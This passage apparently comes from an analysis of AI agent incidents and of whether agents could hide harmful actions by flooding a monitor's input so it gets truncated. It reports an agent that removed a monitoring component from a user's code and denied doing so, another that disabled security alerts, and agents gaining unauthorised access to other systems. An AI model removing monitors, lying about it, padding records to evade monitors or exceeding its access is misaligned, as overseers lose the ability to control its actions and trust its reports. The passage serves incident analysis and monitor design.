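In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more cases in which agents weakened monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, citing The Verge, reports that one agent removed a monitoring component from a user's code and then denied it, and that the other turned off security alerts after misapplying an earlier instruction. OpenAI is still investigating why models do this and is developing tests for it. Neither case involved truncated input. A regular coverage test would also help with this kind of failure,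 because a removed monitor receives no steps.

None of these accounts describes deliberate context flooding or a monitor that missed a harmful action because software had cut its input. They are mostly press reports and company summaries, so the full technical reports on the incidents of summer 2026 could still describe either.

The lack of a known case is also weak evidence because companies disclose few details. Manifold Security, an AI agent security company, has collected 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. In the other 45 or so, truncation could have played a part without any public mention.

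Even a full investigation might not settle whether an agent flooded the record on purpose. A saved copy of the monitor's input can prove that software cut a step, but the extra text may have come from a test suite that printed a long log. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence such as an instruction to lengthen the record or reasoning in which the agent planned to do so.

Companies can still search old records for actions their monitors missed. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, OpenAI is reviewing large amounts of data to find out how far its agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day.
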